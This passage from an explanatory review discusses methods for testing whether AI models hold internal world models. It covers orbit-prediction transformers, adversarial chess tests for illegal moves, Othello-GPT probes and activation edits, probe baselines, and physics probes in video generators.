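where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the model's predictions followed. On one sample of solar systems the answer was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all equally strange. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

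That comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer, because the simple predictor received the masses directly, while a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, and that model still produced a force law with the wrong form.

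A more basic objection is that predicting an orbit doesn't require forces. Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that a transformer can do something similar. The researchers attributed the original model's difficulty to its input format, which cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. They then trained models on continuous coordinates, with some noise added. When a model was given 100 past positions, probes read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. When it was given only two, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

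The model with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately. So a model can fail a test for Newtonian states because it has learned other states that work better for its task. However, these probe results show only that the quantities can be decoded.

The data can also fit more than one law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) compares gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to it. On a circular orbit the distance never changes, so with suitable constants both laws give the same motion. Watching that orbit for longer wouldn't distinguish them, but observing a single orbit at another distance would. The solar systems in the transformer's training data had orbits of many sizes and shapes, so this ambiguity doesn't explain its failure. An assessor should still check whether the training data could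 have distinguished the proposed law from the alternatives.

Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version of the force test on three chatbots, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each chatbot a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to fill in the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. The chatbots could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably had trouble recognising that it applied.

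### Chess games that force an illegal move

Random tests can miss rare errors, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for them. Their program plays legal moves as white against a chess model and wins if the model replies with an illegal move. The most effective version looks one step ahead and picks the move that leads the model to assign the highest probability to an illegal reply.

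They attacked 24 models, which covered six sets of training games and four training methods. Each attack began from 1,000 openings taken from the model's own training data. For models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, the success rates included these:

| Training games | Starting position | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | Familiar opening | 99.6% |
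| 10 million random games | Familiar opening | 97.2% |
| 16 million human games | Familiar opening | Just under 39% |
| 16 million human games | After 20 random moves | 66.7% |
| 16 million human games | After 60 random moves | 86.4% |

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. The model trained on human games looked by far the safest until the attack began from positions that people rarely reach. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this model had learned to play sensible moves, which kept its games close to those in its training data.

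Teaching the rules more directly didn't solve the problem. Some models learned to spread probability evenly over all legal moves, but many of these became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. Training a model to also report the board made hardly any difference.

A single illegal reply proves that a model doesn't always follow the rules. It is less informative about how far the model is from following them, because these games are long and the opponent is trying to provoke illegal replies. When the opponent moved at random from familiar openings, the model trained on human games made an illegal reply in only 11% of games.

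### Inconsistent maps and rare states

People have inconsistent maps too. Someone who has lived in a city for twenty years may sketch two intersecting streets as parallel, and nobody would conclude that the person has no mental map. It also seems harsh to judge a model by states that rarely occur.

The first point is right, and fits the definition of a representation as something that can be wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) give direct evidence for it from the taxi model trained on random walks, whose rides implied flyovers. They could read the current intersection from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. The model then chose the right move for the new place in 93% of 200 cases, compared with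 8% when they used random intersections.

So this model had a good map and used it. Its errors came mostly from losing track of its position, especially when it had already made many moves and was still far from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of training states and 5.4% of states in a test with randomly chosen trips. The internal vectors for different intersections overlap, and in these unfamiliar states the signal for the true position was sometimes so weak that the model chose turns as if it were at another intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns had especially similar vectors, so many of these errors still produced legal turns. The Othello models' grouping of boards by legal moves is therefore compatible with a proper representation of the board.

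The model could fail the compression test without having confused the two routes. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs, of which 94 failed, and in every pair the activations encoded the correct, shared intersection for both routes. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. Strengthening the signal for the true position after each move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, but much of the shortfall remained.

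This defence doesn't apply to the model trained on shortest routes. In that model, the position edit worked in most cases at only 15% of intersections, compared with 94% in the random-walk model. The behavioural tests had ranked the two models correctly. A compression score of 0.5 was weak evidence against an internal map, but low distinction scores and a collapse in performance after a single detour were much better evidence that the model had no reliable map.

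How much rare states should count depends on the claim. If a company says only that its model gives good directions on ordinary trips, an assessor can weight each state by how often it occurs. Even then, a single forced turn should count, because it is an ordinary event for a taxi driver. A claim of generality also covers rare states, so the assessor can't weight states by frequency when testing it.

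Better training can reduce the problem with rare states. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller models on the same random walks for six passes instead of one and got a compression score of 0.65. Adding an objective that made the model predict its own next internal state raised the score to 0.71 and the share of valid rides under heavy detours from 85% to 95%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the released models and got compression scores of 0.52 and 0.56.

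An assessor without access to activations can still get some idea of whether a model lacks a map or has one but has lost track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.17 when the destination was 61 to 99 moves away and 0.98 when it was at most four moves away. A model that didn't represent the two routes as meeting should often fail even with a nearby destination. Shorter continuations give any model fewer chances to fail, so the assessor should run the same comparison on a model known to have a poor map, such as the one trained on shortest routes.

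## Reading and editing a model's internal state: Othello-GPT

Behavioural tests can suggest that a model tracks a map or a board, but an assessor with access to the model's activations can look for a representation of it directly. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small Othello model from Li and colleagues. It is a good first case because a short program can compute the true board after any list of moves, so the assessor knows what a correct internal state would contain.

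In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move passes.

Suppose black opens on C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5, so D5 turns black. White can now reply on C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal only because D5 has just changed colour, which lets white trap it between C6 and the white disc on E4. A program that recorded who placed each disc but ignored flips would still count D5 as white. It would reject C6 and wrongly accept B5, D3 and F5.

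Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million weights. Nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that opened on C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still 0.02%.

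### A probe for every square

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each answer with a weighted sum of the 512 activations. A nonlinear probe first passes the activations through a small extra layer of its own. Always answering "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. The lowest error rates at any layer were these:

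| Network probed | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even random weights pass on some information about the moves, so probes on the untrained network do better than always giving the same answer. That makes the untrained network the useful baseline for the trained ones. Training the network made nonlinear probes much more accurate but barely improved linear probes, and Li and colleagues concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form.

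### Changing one disc

A probe can't show whether the model uses the board, so Li and colleagues also edited it:

1. Run the model on part of a game and read the board with the nonlinear probe.
2. Choose one square and write down a target board on which only that square differs.
3. Shift the activations x in small steps that make the probe report the target board: x(new) = x − α · ∂loss/∂x, where the loss measures how far the probe's answer is from the target and α is the step size.
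4. Repeat the edit at every later layer, because those layers bring in unedited information from earlier moves and partly undo the change.
5. Compare the model's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the target board.

To score an edit, the researchers took the model's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the target board. They then counted the illegal moves in this set and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 is therefore about one wrong move for every 17 boards.

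Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained such a board, so the model can't have memorised which moves follow it. It presumably has some general way of working out the legal moves from a board.

These results bear on all three parts of the definition of a representation. The activations carry information about the board, the model uses that information, and the information can be wrong. After an edit, the internal board doesn't match the actual game, and the model makes the wrong moves we would expect from that false board.

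Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depended on, by flipping each square in turn and recording the change in one move's probability. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which is reasonable for a model that predicts strategic play.

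### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes' failure depended on how the squares were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts black's move at one step and usually white's at the next. The test for a legal move is the same for both players if each disc is described as the current player's or the opponent's. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty". A linear probe then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% when the labels were black, white or empty.

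Arithmetic explains the difference. Let a be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let b be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then a × b, where 1 means black. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a and b, and no weighted sum always equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. So the nonlinear probes probably did a small part of the computation themselves, by converting "mine" and "yours" into colours.

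Editing also became simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector, the probe's "mine" direction for that square, to the activations at each layer:

x(new) = x + α · d

where d is the direction and α sets the strength. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the older method's 0.12. Pushing a square towards "empty" erased its disc, with 0.02 errors.

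Researchers also found a direction in the model's internal state for discs that the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted this direction for one such disc, the model's average error, measured against the board with that disc unflipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The model therefore seems to use information about what has changed as well as about the current board. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" labels.

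Using a separate linear probe for each square treats "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" as unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and so looks for a structure that combines them. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a probe of this kind that was 99.2% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes, which were 99.4% accurate. This suggests that the model represents the board fairly systematically.

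### How a probe can mislead

Van Duijn and colleagues raise the worry that the original nonlinear probes, rather than the model, might have computed the board, because a powerful probe may learn the task from whatever information it receives.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for example. These labels follow no rule of English, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

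| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe could memorise nearly any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

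One objection is that a high control score partly reflects the model, because a probe can memorise labels word by word only if the activations reveal which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a new kind of probe that scored 74% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other results had suggested the opposite.

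Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes in other forms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so knowing the current word or symbol no longer helps a probe predict the label. On one of its tasks, the real probes scored 100%, while control probes scored about 24%, no better than guessing from the position in the sequence.

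The untrained Othello network already provides a partial control. The same nonlinear probes got a quarter of the squares wrong on that network, so they couldn't recover the board from just any mixture of the moves. The trained network might conceivably have arranged the moves in a form that was easier to decode. That became much less plausible once a linear probe could recover the board using the relative labels and edits along the probe's directions had the predicted effects.

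A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models of several sizes. The smallest, with one layer, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could recover most of the board state from one-layer models, but editing their representation of the board didn't change their moves as it should have. In the eight-layer model, probe accuracy was close to its peak in the last two layers, yet edits there had no effect on the next move. The researchers suggest that the model finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses it there. An assessor who edited only the layers with the best probe scores could have concluded that the model doesn't use the board state.

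### Reading a score between a floor and a ceiling

A probe may also score well because the input makes the answer easy to guess. For example, the Othello program that ignores flips is often wrong about colours but still gets most of the board right, and a probe can do equally well if the activations merely record who played where.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from a stated set of simple features of the input. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the whole input. The normalised score is

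U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 if the probe does only as well as the simple features, 1 if it recovers everything the input determines, and negative if it does worse than the simple features.

For Othello, Garg's richest set of simple features records which player placed each disc and how long ago, but never flips anything. Predictors trained on these features get about 80% of squares right. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the linear probe on black, white and empty,

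U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

So its 74% is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The sign of U matters more than its size here, because Garg compared a linear probe with a floor from a more powerful predictor. When the floor also comes from a linear predictor, U is −0.07.

| Labels | Probe | Score | Floor | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
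| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Garg's 92% comes from unrounded figures; the rounded ones in the last row would give about 95%. This result is strong evidence that the model represents the effects of flips in its relative coding. When Garg also added the activations to a linear predictor that already had the simple features, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points for the relative labels but not at all for the colours.

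A nonlinear probe can probably do better than the 0.45 in the middle row. Garg trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues, whose probe was about 98% accurate. With a floor of 0.80, that accuracy would give a U of roughly 0.9, although the two studies used different positions.

The ceiling matters more when the input doesn't determine the answer. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects differ from study to study. When the studies became noisier, the model still recovered about the same share of the available information. The R² of a probe for the studies' total precision dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest a worse representation, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U went from 0.78 to 0.82.

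Garg then computed floors for three well-known claims about language models, using only fragments of the wording:

| Claim | Test | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 represents where places are | World places (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| | New York City places (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Llama-2 represents whether statements are true | Trained on number comparisons, tested on Spanish–English translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |
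| Llama-2-Chat represents its user's age, gender, education and social status | Role-played conversations (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The claim about geography is supported at world scale. The spelling of a place's name predicts a surprising amount about its location, but the probes recover 70–77% of what spelling doesn't explain. Within New York City, where names often include a borough or a street number, the probes do no better than spelling.

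The result for truth is impressive because wording learned from number comparisons is useless for translations, but it doesn't hold for every pair of datasets. On the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was right only 7% of the time on statements that one number is smaller. The wording-only predictor was always wrong on this test, because the cues it had learned now indicated the opposite answer. The probe trained on these comparisons had apparently learned something much closer to wording than to truth.

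The probes predicted user attributes about as well as a simple word-based classifier. The conversations came from chatbots playing users with a given age or education, and the text was full of clues. As Garg notes, such scores neither establish that the model represents its user nor rule it out.

These verdicts depend on the choice of simple features, since richer ones would raise the floor and lower U. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for the language models because nobody can estimate it, and this lowers any positive U. An assessor should therefore choose the features before seeing the probe scores, as Garg recommends, and treat small differences in U as uninformative.

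### How the model works out the board

Knowing that the model represents the board doesn't explain how it computes the board state. A person would start from the opening position and update the board after every move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need a layer for each move to do this in a single pass. A game can have up to 60 moves and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to work out the effects of many moves more or less in parallel.

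In 2024, researchers who had examined individual neurons argued that the model works out the board state with a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) give an example from that work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The opponent has just played A4, so this is right if the opponent also owns D4 and has trapped the two discs in between. But the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours, so if D4 belongs to the player to move, the neuron marks it wrongly and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

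Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron responds to a position. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is D3 theirs?". In the sixth layer (layer 5 in their numbering), trees at most four questions deep predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Many of these neurons detect a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

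To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers switched off those that a tree linked to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. They then compared positions where the diagonal made the move legal with positions where a row or column did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the diagonal cases and 0.8% of the others. The effect is specific, but the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in more than nine out of ten diagonal cases, so the model must have other ways of finding legal moves.

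In the same study, Singh and colleagues checked whether the model holds a second copy of the board. Deleting the directions that a probe uses doesn't prove that the information is gone, because it may also be stored elsewhere. They deleted the directions for each square and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than picking one of the three labels at random. So the model seems to have only one linearly readable board at that layer, however many rules contribute to it.

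### Several sets of rules in one model

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, investigated how a model keeps different rules apart. They trained transformers of the same size on a mixture of two games, usually ordinary Othello and one of these variants:

- NoMidFlip, in which only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour
- DelFlank, in which trapped discs disappear and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs
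- Iago, which is ordinary Othello with the tokens for the squares scrambled

The models reused one internal representation of the board across game variants. Directions learned from ordinary Othello could edit the internal board state in NoMidFlip or DelFlank nearly as well as directions learned from the variant itself. For Iago, the two sets of directions looked unrelated before rotation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (where 1 means the same direction). The best rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions.

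Early in a game, the same sequence of moves may be legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The researchers traced how the model handles this to a small circuit in its middle layers, which responds to squares where the two boards differ. Among moves legal in only one of the games, those legal in ordinary Othello normally received 48% of the probability. Editing the circuit raised this share to 68% or cut it to 1%, depending on the direction of the edit. The model therefore represents the rules in force partly separately from the board, and an experimenter can edit that representation.

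DelFlank gave a different result. On move lists that were legal in both games, a probe read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The same probe worked well on typical DelFlank games, which suggests that the model had learned DelFlank. Chawla and colleagues estimate that of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal Othello after ten moves. A longer list that fits both games therefore almost certainly comes from Othello, and the model loses very little by not tracking the DelFlank board. A low probe score on unusual inputs may mean only that the model has reasonably inferred which game the moves come from.

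### Illegal moves seen from the inside

Cao and colleagues asked whether Othello-GPT's activations also reveal when a move breaks the rules. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move, which were moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player. They took real games and replaced one move with an illegal one. A linear probe on the activations at that move classified moves as legal or illegal with 89% accuracy, although the model's training games contained no illegal moves.

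Without a baseline, the 89% is hard to interpret. The probe was worst at distinguishing legal moves from moves onto squares that had already been played, even though these violations are visible in the list of moves and simple features should detect them. The information may be less accessible in the activations than in the input, perhaps because the model never needed it in this form.

A second detector needed no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the activations change from one move to the next, because they tend to change less than usual around an illegal move. Its AUROC was about 0.68, rising to about 0.75 when the researchers first ran the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents them using a few active features from a large set. The detector is better than chance but far from reliable. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to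 future work.

They also had the model generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 were legal throughout. If the errors were spread evenly, the other 115 games would imply that about one move in 500 was illegal, some twenty times the 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported. The two figures measure different things because Li and colleagues checked only the model's top choice, whereas sampling sometimes picks a move to which the model gives a low probability.

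### Whether many local rules amount to a world model

Those who doubt that Othello-GPT has a world model can fairly say that it hasn't learned the rules of Othello as a person would. A few lines of code can express the rules for every square and direction, but the network uses separate neurons for separate places on the board, and its rules sometimes conflict. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about mid-game on, the model often has the legal moves right in an earlier layer, before its representation of the board is fully correct. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board could do well.

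The opposite view is that the number and size of the rules don't matter. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the board and the rules. A conventional program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if a chip did them all at once, an observer might miss the general rule behind them. Since the network can't update its board one move at a time, a collection of parallel rules may be close to the best method available to it. The network still uses its internal board in the endgame, since edits to the board there left only 0.11 errors on average.

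The second view seems right about the current state of the board. The definition of a representation places no condition on how the model arrived at the internal state. Local rules satisfy the definition if they jointly produce one accurate board that then determines the moves, even in impossible positions. The consistency measures applied to the model trained on random games also support this view.

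The case is weaker for the other half of a world model, how one state leads to the next. The model represents flips and uses that information, but much of what researchers know about how it computes flips comes from individual examples. Singh and colleagues mention later work that found more global circuits for passing on changes of ownership, so local rules are probably not the whole mechanism.

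The dispute also bears on whether what Othello-GPT learned would generalize. A person who understands the trapping rule could play on a ten-by-ten board immediately, but neurons tied to particular squares would not help with the added squares. So an assessor could accept that Othello-GPT represents the board and still deny that it has learned the rule in a form that would extend to other boards.

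### How far a toy model generalises

The basic finding has held up in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on all of the roughly 20 million random games, each model made an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. They could also align the models' internal vectors closely with each other. This shows that the networks learned similar features, but it is less direct evidence that they represent the board than probes and edits are, since any structure shared by the training games could make the vectors similar. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar probe and editing results for chess and extends the question to poker, which involves chance.

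All of these experiments use games with a known state and an enormous supply of clean examples. Even within Othello, the training data made a large difference. The championship model had weaker probe scores and made illegal moves. Chawla and colleagues tested only one size of network and only equal mixtures of two games, whereas a chatbot's training text mixes many sources whose rules nobody has written down. The Othello experiments show that predicting the next token can produce a representation that the model uses, but they don't show how often it does.

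The methods used on Othello-GPT carry over to chatbots more easily than the result does, but they are harder to apply there. In Othello, researchers could compute the correct state of each of the 64 squares, and linear probes still failed until researchers chose the right labels. There is no agreed list of what a chatbot's internal representation of its user should contain, so a probe may fail only because researchers looked for the wrong quantity. If a probe succeeds, researchers still need a baseline to show that it detected more than the user's choice of words.

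## Judging a case where the internal state and the output disagree: physics inside video models

Othello-GPT was a fairly easy case because its internal board and its moves agreed. Video models are harder to judge. In the parameter sweeps, the gravity in CogVideoX's videos of falling objects depended on the random seed and not on the request, which suggests that the model doesn't represent gravity. But a linear probe can read the strength of gravity from the activations of CogVideoX-1.5, a model from the same family, with an R² of 0.90, which suggests that these models do represent it.

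### Getting the internal state that goes with a real video

To train a probe, researchers need activations for clips whose physics they already know. They got Othello-GPT's activations by feeding in the moves, but a video diffusion model takes a noisy latent as input, and a real clip has no added noise.

The simpler solution is to add some. Researchers compress the clip with the model's autoencoder, mix the result with random noise and run the network once:

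Z(t) = (1 − t) · noise + t · Z(clean)

The network processed mixtures like this during training, and one pass per noise level takes little compute. But a deterministic sampler would reach this clip from one particular noise latent, along one path, and a random mixture is almost certainly not on that path.

Esmati and colleagues run the sampler backwards instead. They start from the clean latent and undo one step at a time:

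Z(earlier) = Z(later) − Δt · v(Z(later), t(later))

An exact reversal would need the network's output at the earlier point, which is not yet known. The method instead uses the output at the later point as an approximation, with an error proportional to the step size. Running the sampler forwards from the recovered noise reproduces the original clip with minor artifacts.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good activations, however. With 100 backward steps, probes on a small version of Wan distinguished physically possible clips from impossible ones with 82% accuracy. With 20 steps, the reconstructed clip lost only a little quality, but accuracy fell to 57%. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical information belongs to the exact path. That may be too strong, since other researchers get good results by adding noise directly. The 20-step states may just be poor inputs, neither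 on the path nor much like the mixtures the model was trained on.

With both methods, the model receives the whole motion and only has to process it. The failures in earlier tests occurred when a model started from pure noise and had to produce the motion itself. Some of the disagreement between probes and output may therefore come from comparing two different tasks.

### Possible and impossible clips

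Esmati and colleagues used two sets of clips, IntPhys and InfLevel, in which some events are physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, changing shape while out of view or passing through another object. They averaged each transformer block's activations over the clip and trained a linear probe on the averages to classify the clip as possible or impossible.

The researchers compared three video generators (Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video) with four encoders, which turn a video into activations but don't generate any. One of the encoders, V-JEPA 2, learns by predicting the internal features of hidden parts of a video. When Wan's input was halfway between noise and clean video, probes on its activations were 81.27% accurate on average, compared with 71.36% for the large version of V-JEPA 2. All three generators scored higher than all four encoders.

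These figures are averages over all the blocks in a network, which lowers the score of a model whose information is concentrated in some of them, as V-JEPA 2's seems to be. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes on its early layers did little better than chance on IntPhys, but accuracy rose to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. Wan's best block reached 88.9%, so the two models may do about equally well at their best blocks. On IntPhys 2, a harder set with moving cameras, Esmati and colleagues found that every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%, and the generators had no overall advantage.

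They also probed the compressed clip before it entered the transformer, and accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. They concluded that the transformer constructs the information about plausibility. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes this. Averaging a clip over time removes most of the change that occurs when an object vanishes. Ghorbani instead divided each compressed frame into a 4×4 grid and measured how much each cell changed from one frame to the next. A linear readout of these measurements picked the possible clip from a pair 77.9% of the time.

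The information was therefore already in the input. It had to be, because the network computes its activations from the compressed clip, the prompt and random noise, and can't add facts about the clip that none of them contain. The transformer probably still makes the information easier to read. When Ghorbani's readout judged clips one at a time, its best accuracy was 62.1%, well below the 81% for Wan, although that figure also covers InfLevel.

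Esmati and colleagues tested which blocks matter during generation by adding noise to one block's activations at a time while Wan generated a clip. They then ran the finished clip backwards and measured how much the probes' plausibility scores fell. Corrupting blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect, although plausibility was easiest to decode at block 22 of 30. In LTX-Video, corruption had the largest effect in the early and late blocks, while plausibility was easiest to decode in the blocks between them.

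An assessor who used probe accuracy to choose where to intervene could therefore pick the wrong blocks, as with the last layers of Othello-GPT. But the experiment is weaker evidence about physics than it might seem, because noise in an early block disturbs everything computed after it, and the researchers report no comparison with an unrelated property such as colour. They also used the probes themselves to measure whether the clip became less plausible.

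### Speed, momentum and gravity in simulated scenes

A probe for plausibility might detect only that something odd happened, so Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, trained probes to predict physical quantities. They simulated 200 clips each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a thrown ball, so they knew the exact speed, momentum and gravity in every clip. They added noise to the clips, ran them through three larger generators with an empty prompt and the true first frame, and averaged the activations over a small disc around each object.

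Their baseline was a linear probe on the model's own input, which consists of the noisy compressed clip and the clean first frame, averaged over the same disc. The table gives R² with equal amounts of signal and noise, and the baseline in brackets:

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
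| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Gravity, averaged over the whole picture | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.23 (−0.07) | 0.17 (0.01) |

The speed scores are less informative than the gravity scores, although they look the most impressive, because speed can mostly be read from the input itself. Wan's normalised gravity score, measured as the fraction of the distance from the baseline to 1, is about 0.89. Ghorbani's objection applies here too, since a more flexible readout of the input might raise the baseline.

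The last row shows that the information is local, since the probes can hardly recover gravity without the disc, which covers only 1–2% of the picture. Even the activations for a single compressed frame gave an R² of 0.41 to 0.81 for gravity, compared with about 0.1 for the same frame before the transformer. Gravity affects how speed changes, which a single photograph can't show, so the network must have gathered information from other frames and stored it at the ball.

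Kneifl and colleagues used the ball's position from the simulator to make a disc follow the ball, so the disc's movement could itself have given the probes information about the ball's path. To check, they moved a second disc along the mirror image of that path, where there was no ball. Probes on this disc could still partly recover directional quantities, though much less well than probes at the ball. So some of the score may come from the disc's movement, but probably not most of it.

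The researchers also tested the probes in new scenes, replacing the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a can, the overhead camera with a side view, and two balls with five. The unchanged probes did badly, with a median R² of 0.16. But their predictions usually rose and fell with the true values, so the researchers used ten clips from each new scene to correct the scale and offset. The median R² was then 0.88 for Wan, 0.91 for CogVideoX and only 0.30 for Open-Sora. None of these tests covered gravity. The simulated gravity was also less than a sixth of the Moon's, to keep the ball in the air, so the gravity result comes from a narrow range of very slow throws.

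### Reversing the direction of a rolling ball

Kneifl and colleagues then tested whether the models use the information that the probes detect. They took 52 seeds for which a model had generated a ball rolling left, and regenerated the clips while shifting one block's activations towards the probe's "right" direction. They applied this shift only during the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the latent is still mostly noise.

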